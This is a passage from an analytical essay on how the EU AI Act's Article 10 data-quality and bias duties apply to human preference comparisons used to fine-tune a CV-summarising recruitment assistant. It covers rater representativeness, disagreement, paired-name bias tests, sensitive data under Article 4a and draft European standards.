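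Article 25(4) could fill some of these gaps, but the supplier may have no bias test results to share, because Chapter V does not require it to test its comparisons for bias. It also may not know where every record came from. If it trained partly on answers ranked by another company's model, the human judgements behind those rankings belong to a company that the recruitment firm has no contact with.

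Even with complete access, the firm would face problems of expertise and cost. It would have to search a million records for those that affect how the model describes applicants, and even a comparison of answers about a recipe might do so indirectly by rewarding a confident tone. The supplier is better placed to do this search, but it does not know every purpose for which its customers use the model.

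### Proposed answers

Schnurr relies mainly on contracts. Downstream providers have a commercial reason to choose suppliers that help them comply, which gives suppliers a reason to prepare the information in advance. The AI Office may also publish voluntary model terms, which could include standard questions about feedback data. But the recruitment firm is a small customer of a large laboratory and may have to accept whatever the laboratory offers. Schnurr acknowledges that such differences in power and information can prevent the parties from solving the problem by agreement.

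Schnurr suggests that a supplier could open sensitive records to a regulator or a trusted private auditor. An auditor could examine the supplier's comparisons, test for particular biases and give the firm a report without revealing the raters' guidance. Auditing would suit feedback data well, because one audit could serve hundreds of customers. Schnurr notes that Article 25(4) gives neither arrangement a separate legal basis. The firm and supplier could agree on an auditor in their contract, but sending information to a regulator instead of the firm would need official guidance.

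The firm could also test the finished assistant. According to Schnurr, a provider can in principle test the performance of a complete system by itself, although information from suppliers helps to explain any failures. The firm might take 1,000 CVs, make two versions of each that differ only in the applicant's first name, and see whom the assistant recommends for interview:

| Result for each pair | Number of pairs |
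|---|---|
| Both versions recommended | 210 |
| Only the version with a man's name | 90 |
| Only the version with a woman's name | 50 |
| Neither | 650 |

The assistant recommends 30 per cent of the CVs with men's names and 26 per cent of those with women's names. In the 140 pairs where it recommends only one of the two CVs, it picks the one with the man's name 90 times and the one with the woman's name 50 times. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 12, not 40. The firm therefore has good evidence of bias, even though it has seen none of its supplier's records.

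The firm can also find out roughly where the bias entered. If it runs the same test on the licensed model before fine-tuning and finds a gap of three percentage points, most of the final four-point gap existed before fine-tuning. The test cannot show how much of that earlier gap came from the supplier's raters and how much from the web pages used in the model's earlier training. It also covers only the biases the firm thought to look for, and a good result would not prove that the supplier's comparisons were representative. Testing can reduce the risk to applicants, but Article 10 also sets requirements for the data.

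Another answer is to limit each provider's duty to the data it controls. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* analyses duties along the value chain in terms of control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. For the supplier's comparisons, control and capability favour placing the duty on the supplier, which controls the records and can examine them, while foreseeability and benefit favour placing it on the recruitment firm, which can foresee the use and profits directly from it.

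The text of Article 10 gives little support to a limit based on control, though such a limit would be easy to apply. The legislators limited Article 26(4) to input data under a deployer's control and similarly limited a provider's duty to keep automatic logs, but they put no such wording in Article 10. A court could still reach much the same result by holding that the firm did not develop its assistant on the basis of the supplier's comparisons, or by accepting that the firm had done what was possible.

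Technical standards could settle some of this, but they are late. In May 2023, the European Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards on high-risk AI. By October 2026, those bodies had published only one, on quality management.

In the meantime, the firm can reasonably follow Article 10(2)(h), which requires providers to identify data gaps or shortcomings that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. The firm could request the information that Articles 53(1)(b) and 25(4) entitle it to, record what the supplier would not or could not provide, and test for the biases that the missing records might contain. These steps would not excuse a serious gap. If the tests showed that the model treated women's CVs less favourably and the firm could not correct this, it would have to find another model.

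## What representativeness and bias checks would mean for human preferences

The recruitment firm may never see its supplier's records, but it holds all 20,000 of its own comparisons. If Article 10 covers them, the firm has to make them sufficiently representative, free them of errors as far as possible and check them for harmful bias. Engineers know roughly what these duties mean for photographs or loan records, but with opinions the firm first has to decide whose opinions it needs and what would count as an error.

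### Whose judgement the comparisons should represent

The assistant involves applicants, the recruiters who use it and the raters who helped to train it. The European Commission's text of Article 10(3) mentions only the applicants, and only "where applicable", so the firm can meet that part of the duty by choosing its CVs well.

The other requirement in Article 10(3), that data be "sufficiently representative" in view of the intended purpose, is wider. A sample can only represent a particular population, and to identify that population the firm has to decide what a rater's choice is meant to measure, which Article 10(2)(d) already requires it to consider. If the choice is meant to measure usefulness to a recruiter, the relevant population is recruiters. If it is meant to measure fairness to the applicant, recruiters' opinions alone are poor evidence, and the firm needs people who can recognise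 an unfair description. If raters only check that a summary matches the CV, almost any careful reader of the language is suitable.

On this view, Article 10 requires raters whose judgement is good evidence of whatever the firm wants its assistant to learn. They need not be a cross-section of the EU's population for every product.

Article 10(4) also requires data sets to take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural and functional setting in which the system will be used, as far as its intended purpose requires. For feedback data, this arguably includes the conditions in which people judge. Applicants in some countries put a photograph and date of birth on their CVs, and a rater unfamiliar with this practice may mark down an accurate summary that mentions these details. A hospital and a warehouse look for different things in the same work history. Recruiters may skim 200 summaries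 in an afternoon, while a paid rater reads two closely and may reward detail that a recruiter would find a nuisance.

### Forty raters and 20,000 comparisons

Suppose the firm chose its CVs carefully but hired whoever was available to judge the summaries:

| | Expected applicants | CVs in the comparisons | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Over fifty | 25 per cent | 25 per cent | 5 per cent (two people) |
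| Countries | Five | Five | One |
| Experience of recruiting | Not relevant | Not relevant | None |

The CVs are representative of applicants, but the judgements reflect the preferences of 40 people in one country, none of whom has hired anyone.

The large number of comparisons hides how few people made them. Survey statisticians correct for this with a simple formula:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

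Here n is the number of judgements, m is the number per rater, and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in judgements that comes from lasting differences between raters. If ρ is 0.05, the firm's 20,000 judgements at 500 per rater carry about as much information on a wider population's preferences as 770 judgements from 770 different people. If 1,000 raters had made 20 judgements each, the figure would be about 10,300. Both figures assume that the firm drew its raters at random from the right population, which it did not.

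The firm may combine several data sets to meet the standard, but it is short of human judgements, so adding more CVs would not help. It could give extra weight to the two raters over fifty, but that would also magnify their personal habits. Weighting also cannot add the views of recruiters in the other four countries.

A second set of comparisons from working recruiters could fill the gap, provided that it has enough influence on training. Suppose the original raters prefer summaries that stress an unbroken career in 70 per cent of the relevant pairs, and a broad group of recruiters prefers them in 45 per cent. If the firm adds 2,000 comparisons from the recruiters to its original 20,000, the combined rate is still about 68 per cent. If it gives the two sets equal weight, the rate falls to 57.5 per cent. The data files are the same in both cases, so anyone assessing the combination also has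 to check the weights.

### What counts as an error

Raters often disagree. Lodoen and Orchard cite an agreement rate of 76 per cent among raters whom OpenAI had screened for agreement, and 63 per cent among Anthropic's raters. If every pair of answers had one right choice and raters made mistakes independently, 63 per cent agreement would mean each rater was wrong about a quarter of the time (0.755² + 0.245² ≈ 0.63). That error rate would put nearly 5,000 wrong labels in the firm's file.

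A more plausible explanation is that many pairs have no right choice. "Free of errors" therefore cannot sensibly mean "free of disagreement", and the firm has to work out why people disagreed.

| Reason for a disputed choice | Example | How the firm can recognise it | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual mistake | The rater prefers a summary that turns three years' experience into eight | Compare the summary with the CV | Yes |
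| Inattention | The rater always clicks the answer on the left | Repeat some pairs in reverse order | Yes |
| Unclear guidance | Some raters think "better" means shorter, others fuller | Ask raters for their reasons | Arguably, but the firm's own |
| Difference of values | One rater puts potential above experience | The choice is stable and the rater can explain it | No |

The firm cannot make these distinctions from its file yet. Each of the 20,000 comparisons comes from a single rater, so there is no record of disagreement. The firm would need several people to judge some of the same pairs, and some people to judge the same pair twice.

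In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues recommend the second check as a measure of how stable labels are over time, but their systematic review of language-processing research found that few studies report it. The firm could show each rater 50 earlier pairs again with the summaries in the opposite order. Someone who always clicks on the left would reverse every choice. Someone who clicked at random on one pair in five and was otherwise consistent would reverse about 18 per cent. Attentive raters also change their minds about close calls, so a moderate rate of reversals is a reason to look further but does not prove carelessness.

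Repetition won't catch a rater who misreads the guidance the same way each time, and it won't catch factual mistakes. A rater may choose the summary with the invented experience both times because it reads better.

Once the firm knows why raters disagreed, it can correct factual mistakes, replace careless judgements and rewrite unclear guidance. Differences of value should stay in the data. If seven of ten raters prefer summary A and the firm records only the majority's choice, it discards three judgements and overstates how much the raters agreed. If it keeps all ten records, a reward model can learn that A has about a 70 per cent chance of being preferred. Letting raters mark a tie would also prevent some false certainty, because a rater who finds two summaries equally good would not have to record a preference for one.

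### Experiments on who the raters are

The choice of raters matters in practice only if different people judge differently. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) tested this on content moderation. They recruited 1,000 people through two crowdwork sites and showed each 20 pairs of online comments, often toxic, that were similar except for the group mentioned, such as a different religion. Participants decided whether it would be unfair to delete one comment and keep the other, and guessed how the average American would answer.

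The figures below are odds ratios for accepting unequal treatment of the two comments. A ratio of 1 means no difference from the comparison group. An asterisk marks a difference that the paper reports as statistically significant.

| Raters (comparison group) | Own opinion | Guess at the average American's |
|---|---|---|
| Men (women) | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| White (non-white) | 0.94 | 0.91* |
| 38 or older (under 38) | 0.85* | 1.27* |
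| Independents (Democrats) | 0.81* | 0.68* |
| Republicans (Democrats) | 1.10 | 1.13* |
| High school only (bachelor's degree) | 0.79* | 0.72* |
| LGBTQ+ (not LGBTQ+) | 0.94 | 1.25* |

The statistically significant effects on people's own opinions are modest. If 30 per cent of younger raters accepted unequal treatment, an odds ratio of 0.85 would put the figure for older raters at about 27 per cent. The paper's discussion describes the age effect in the opposite direction, but its figures imply this one. Gender made no detectable difference to either answer, and race made none to people's own opinions. A firm that balanced its raters only by gender would have gained little here.

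The raters' guesses about what others think varied more with their background than their own opinions did. The recruitment firm might try the cheap remedy of keeping the same 40 raters and telling them to choose as a recruiter would, but this finding suggests that the instruction may replace one skew with another.

Lerner and colleagues then trained classifiers, models that sort items into categories, to predict the judgements of different groups. The choice of group significantly changed how the classifiers behaved. But a classifier trained on one group's judgements did not usually predict that group better than classifiers trained on other groups. Some groups, such as people aged 38 and over, were easier to predict whatever data the classifier was trained on. Matching the raters to a population therefore does not guarantee a model that fits that population best. For people who belonged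 to several of the groups, combining the groups' classifiers with equal weight worked better than using a single classifier that counted every judgement equally.

The experiment's results may not carry over to CV summaries, which may divide people less or along other lines. The researchers chose 1,500 pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed most, so the differences may be larger than on ordinary material. The comments were in English, the comparison was with American opinion, and the trained models predicted fairness judgements but did not generate text. More recent work on safety labels is consistent with the positive results. In *DisaBench* (2026), the harms that raters judged worst matched their own experience of disability.

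The data set cost about 4,000 dollars in payments and site fees. It contains 20,000 judgements, as many as the recruitment firm has, from 25 times as many people. Comparing CV summaries takes longer than comparing short comments, and experienced recruiters cost more than crowdworkers, but a small firm may still be able to afford a wider group of raters.

### How a provider could test for bias

*It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) points out that the Act does not define "bias" and that computer scientists use the word in many senses. Article 10(2)(f), however, covers only biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, so a difference between groups of raters is not in itself a bias that the firm must correct. For example, if younger raters like bullet points and older ones like full sentences, no applicant is worse off.

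EU law distinguishes direct discrimination, which is less favourable treatment because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral criterion disadvantages a protected group. Meding notes that direct discrimination requires no intent, and that indirect discrimination can be justified by a legitimate aim pursued by appropriate means. Raters can discriminate directly by describing women's achievements less favourably than men's, or indirectly by rewarding unbroken careers, which disadvantages women even if no one is thinking about sex.

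The firm could test whether its raters' backgrounds matter by giving the same pairs to two groups, for example 20 raters under forty and 20 over forty, and comparing how often each group prefers the summary that dwells on a career gap. Whether the test can detect a difference depends mainly on the number of raters. If individual rates typically vary by 15 percentage points around the group's average, the difference between two groups of 20 has a standard error of 15 × √(2/20), or about 4.7 points, so the firm could reliably detect only gaps of around ten points or more. With 500 raters in each group, the standard error falls to about one point. Finding no difference among 40 raters is therefore weak evidence that none exists, and an effect as small as the age difference in Lerner and colleagues' experiment would probably go unnoticed.

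This test also misses any prejudice that both groups share. A better one changes the applicant instead of the rater. The firm prepares CVs that are identical except for the first name and asks raters to choose between a confident summary and a modest one. Each rater sees some CVs with women's names and some with men's, but never both versions of one CV:

| Name on the CV | Judgements | Confident summary preferred |
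|---|---|---|
| A man's | 2,000 | 64 per cent |
| A woman's | 2,000 | 55 per cent |

Chance would typically produce a gap of one or two points, so a gap of nine would be good evidence that the raters apply different standards to men and women. Every rater judges both kinds of CV, so a rater who loves confident summaries raises both figures without distorting the comparison. Forty raters can be enough for this test, but it shows only how those 40 behave.

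The last step is to check whether the bias affects the product. The firm can train a separate version of the assistant on each group's comparisons, or train one version with the suspect comparisons and one without, then run the versions on the same CVs. If the summaries of women's CVs improve when the firm removes or outweighs certain judgements, it has found a source of the bias and a way to mitigate it under Article 10(2)(g). If nothing changes, the raters may still be biased, but their bias matters less for this system.

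The firm should choose its measure of fairness before it sees the results. Meding explains that some common measures are mathematically incompatible, so no system can satisfy them all, and a developer who tries several can report whichever makes the system look fair.

### Raters' sensitive data and Article 4a

To compare groups of raters, the firm must know who belongs to which group. Age, sex, education and work experience are ordinary personal data, which the firm can collect under the general rules of data protection law. Ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation are among the special categories, which that law protects much more strictly. In Lerner and colleagues' experiment, the three characteristics with significant effects on people's own opinions were age and education, which are ordinary personal data, and politics, which falls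 within a special category.

Article 4a permits providers of high-risk systems to process special categories in exceptional cases, to the extent "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias under Article 10(2)(f) and (g). Its wording is not limited to data about the people on whom the system is used, so it can cover raters. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* lists six conditions, which would affect the recruitment firm as follows:

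- (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be unable to do the job effectively. The firm should therefore try the test with altered names first, since it needs no sensitive information about the raters.
- (b) The firm must limit re-use of the data by technical means and protect them with state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymisation. In a group of 40, replacing names with codes may not hide the only rater who belongs to a small minority.
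- (c) It must control and document access, and bind those with access to confidentiality.
- (d) No other party may receive or access the data. This is awkward if the raters work for an outside company that keeps their records.
- (e) The firm must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. To repeat the test on a later version, it may have to ask the raters again.
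- (f) Its records must explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

An anonymous survey could show the firm how many of its raters belong to each group, but it could not link their answers to their choices, which the firm would need to do to compare the groups. The need for that link is probably the best argument for strict necessity, but only where the firm has some reason to suspect that choices differ along ethnic, religious or political lines.

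The legislators kept the condition narrow on the advice of the EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS. According to the National Law Review, the authorities' January 2026 joint opinion on the draft Omnibus recommended that such processing remain allowed only where strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards. The authorities are also preparing guidelines with the Commission on how data protection law and the AI Act apply together.

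Raters may refuse to answer questions about sensitive characteristics such as religion. Article 4a permits the firm to process sensitive data but does not oblige anyone to disclose it, though people who depend on rating work may doubt that such questions are optional. If the raters who refuse judge differently from those who answer, the bias test will be misleading.

The permission for high-risk providers to use sensitive data refers to bias checks under Article 10(2)(f) and (g). If feedback data fell outside Article 10, as the narrow reading holds, these providers could hardly rely on that permission to examine their raters. Nor could they use Article 4a(2), which covers providers of other systems and of models. Oddly, a laboratory could then use sensitive data to look for bias among the raters of its general-purpose model, but the maker of a recruitment tool could not do so for its own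 raters.

### Majority opinion and expert judgement

A representative group of raters will reproduce the prejudices of the population it represents. If most recruiters distrust applicants who have changed careers, a perfectly representative sample of recruiters will train the same bias into the assistant. Some tasks also require knowledge that most people lack, so a cross-section of the public shouldn't decide, for example, which of two summaries of a patient's symptoms is safer.

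There is some evidence, though very thin, that screening raters for ability makes their judgements more consistent. Alsagheer, Kamal and Kamal (2025), in *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave people a reasoning test and then had them judge twice whether a language model's answers were correct. High scorers repeated 92 per cent of their judgements, and low scorers 45 per cent. The experiment had only ten participants, and a single doctoral student wrote the expert answers. Raters choosing yes or no at random would repeat about half their judgements, so the low scorers' result suggests that something other than weak reasoning affected it. The questions also had right answers, unlike many preference comparisons.

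Article 10(3) can allow for expertise because it measures representativeness against the intended purpose. For the patient summaries, the relevant population is competent clinicians, and a sample of the public would be unsuitable even if it matched the census. The recruitment assistant is meant to help employers find suitable applicants lawfully, so recruiters' views on what makes a summary useful are good evidence, but their prejudices are not.

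This reply gives a provider much freedom, since the provider defines the purpose. A firm could describe its purpose as predicting what recruiters will like, then defend any prejudice in the data as accurate. Article 10(2)(f) and (g) prevent this, because the duty to look for and reduce harmful bias applies even to a data set that represents its population perfectly. If the two duties conflict, a firm should not preserve unlawful discrimination to keep its data representative.

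Experts, as a group, also have their own habits. Alsagheer and colleagues recommend giving more weight to reliable raters but warn that a homogeneous group can train a model to reflect the outlook of a few people. A provider that selects raters for their agreement with an expert will tend to remove honest differences of value along with mistakes.

The firm can avoid much of this conflict by having different groups judge different qualities. Trained checkers could judge whether a summary is accurate, recruiters from all five countries whether it is useful, and people who know discrimination law, or have experienced discrimination in hiring, whether it is fair. A summary that fails on accuracy or fairness would lose the comparison however much recruiters liked it. The firm would still have to choose the order of priority, but it would make that choice openly and could record it as a design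 choice under Article 10(2)(a).

### The draft European standards

A provider would normally look to a technical standard for the details. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Two such standards are in preparation for Article 10. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes the first, prEN 18284, as setting metrics and methods for the representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness of data sets. The second, prEN 18283, deals with assessing and treating bias.

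The drafts are confidential, but outlines from June 2025 show that they covered human labels. Davenport (2025), convenor of the responsible working group, sets out the outlines in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. The data standard then had one chapter on raw data and another on annotations, with headings on "Debiasing Annotations" and on poisoned annotations, which someone has tampered with. The bias standard also treated reducing bias in annotations separately from reducing it in raw data. Preference comparisons would fit this division well, with the CV and the two summaries as raw data and the rater's choice as the annotation. Neither outline has a heading for preferences or reinforcement learning.

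Davenport asked for help with measures of bias, so the part that providers would most want to copy was unfinished. The group was also not standardising the permission to use sensitive data, then still in Article 10(5). Davenport explained that the permission was not a requirement, and that the committee lacked specific knowledge of how to standardise terms such as "strictly necessary".

The draft standard prEN 18283 may cover less bias than Article 10(2)(f) does. According to ETUC, it addresses bias that the provider or deployer does not intend. The abstract on *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, is less restrictive, saying only that the standard "includes" unwanted bias. If a firm deliberately instructs its raters to prefer unbroken careers, the resulting bias is intended, and on ETUC's description the standard might not cover it. Article 10(2)(f)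 has no exception for intended bias, so the firm would still have to examine the effect on applicants.

A published standard already partly covers this subject. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), number 5259-4 in a series on data quality, became a European standard unchanged in May 2025. Its scope includes guidance on labelling training data for supervised learning and, separately, on reinforcement learning. The contents list in the German edition, DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), shows a labelling chapter of about six pages, with headings on specifications, participants' roles, task assignment, quality checks and revision of results. The chapter on reinforcement learning is less than two pages long, and none of its headings mentions human feedback.

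Human feedback falls between the two chapters because people label the comparisons and reinforcement learning then uses a model trained on those labels. The labelling chapter looks more useful to the recruitment firm because the firm's problems lie with the raters. Following that chapter would be good evidence of care, but a European standard creates a presumption of compliance with the Act only if the Commission has published its reference for that purpose.

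The two drafts are late. In February 2026, ETUC reported that the working group aimed to send both to the Commission by 15 June. A public enquiry would follow, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed both as under development.

The data standards may now move faster. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets a standard skip the usual formal vote if it wins its enquiry vote. The standards bodies then deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version. The quality management draft failed its enquiry vote in January 2026, after 1,288 comments, but was in print by July. The data standards could therefore still arrive before December 2027. But if the enquiry draft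 of prEN 18284 contains nothing on preference comparisons and wins its vote, anyone who asks for a passage on them may have to wait for the second edition.
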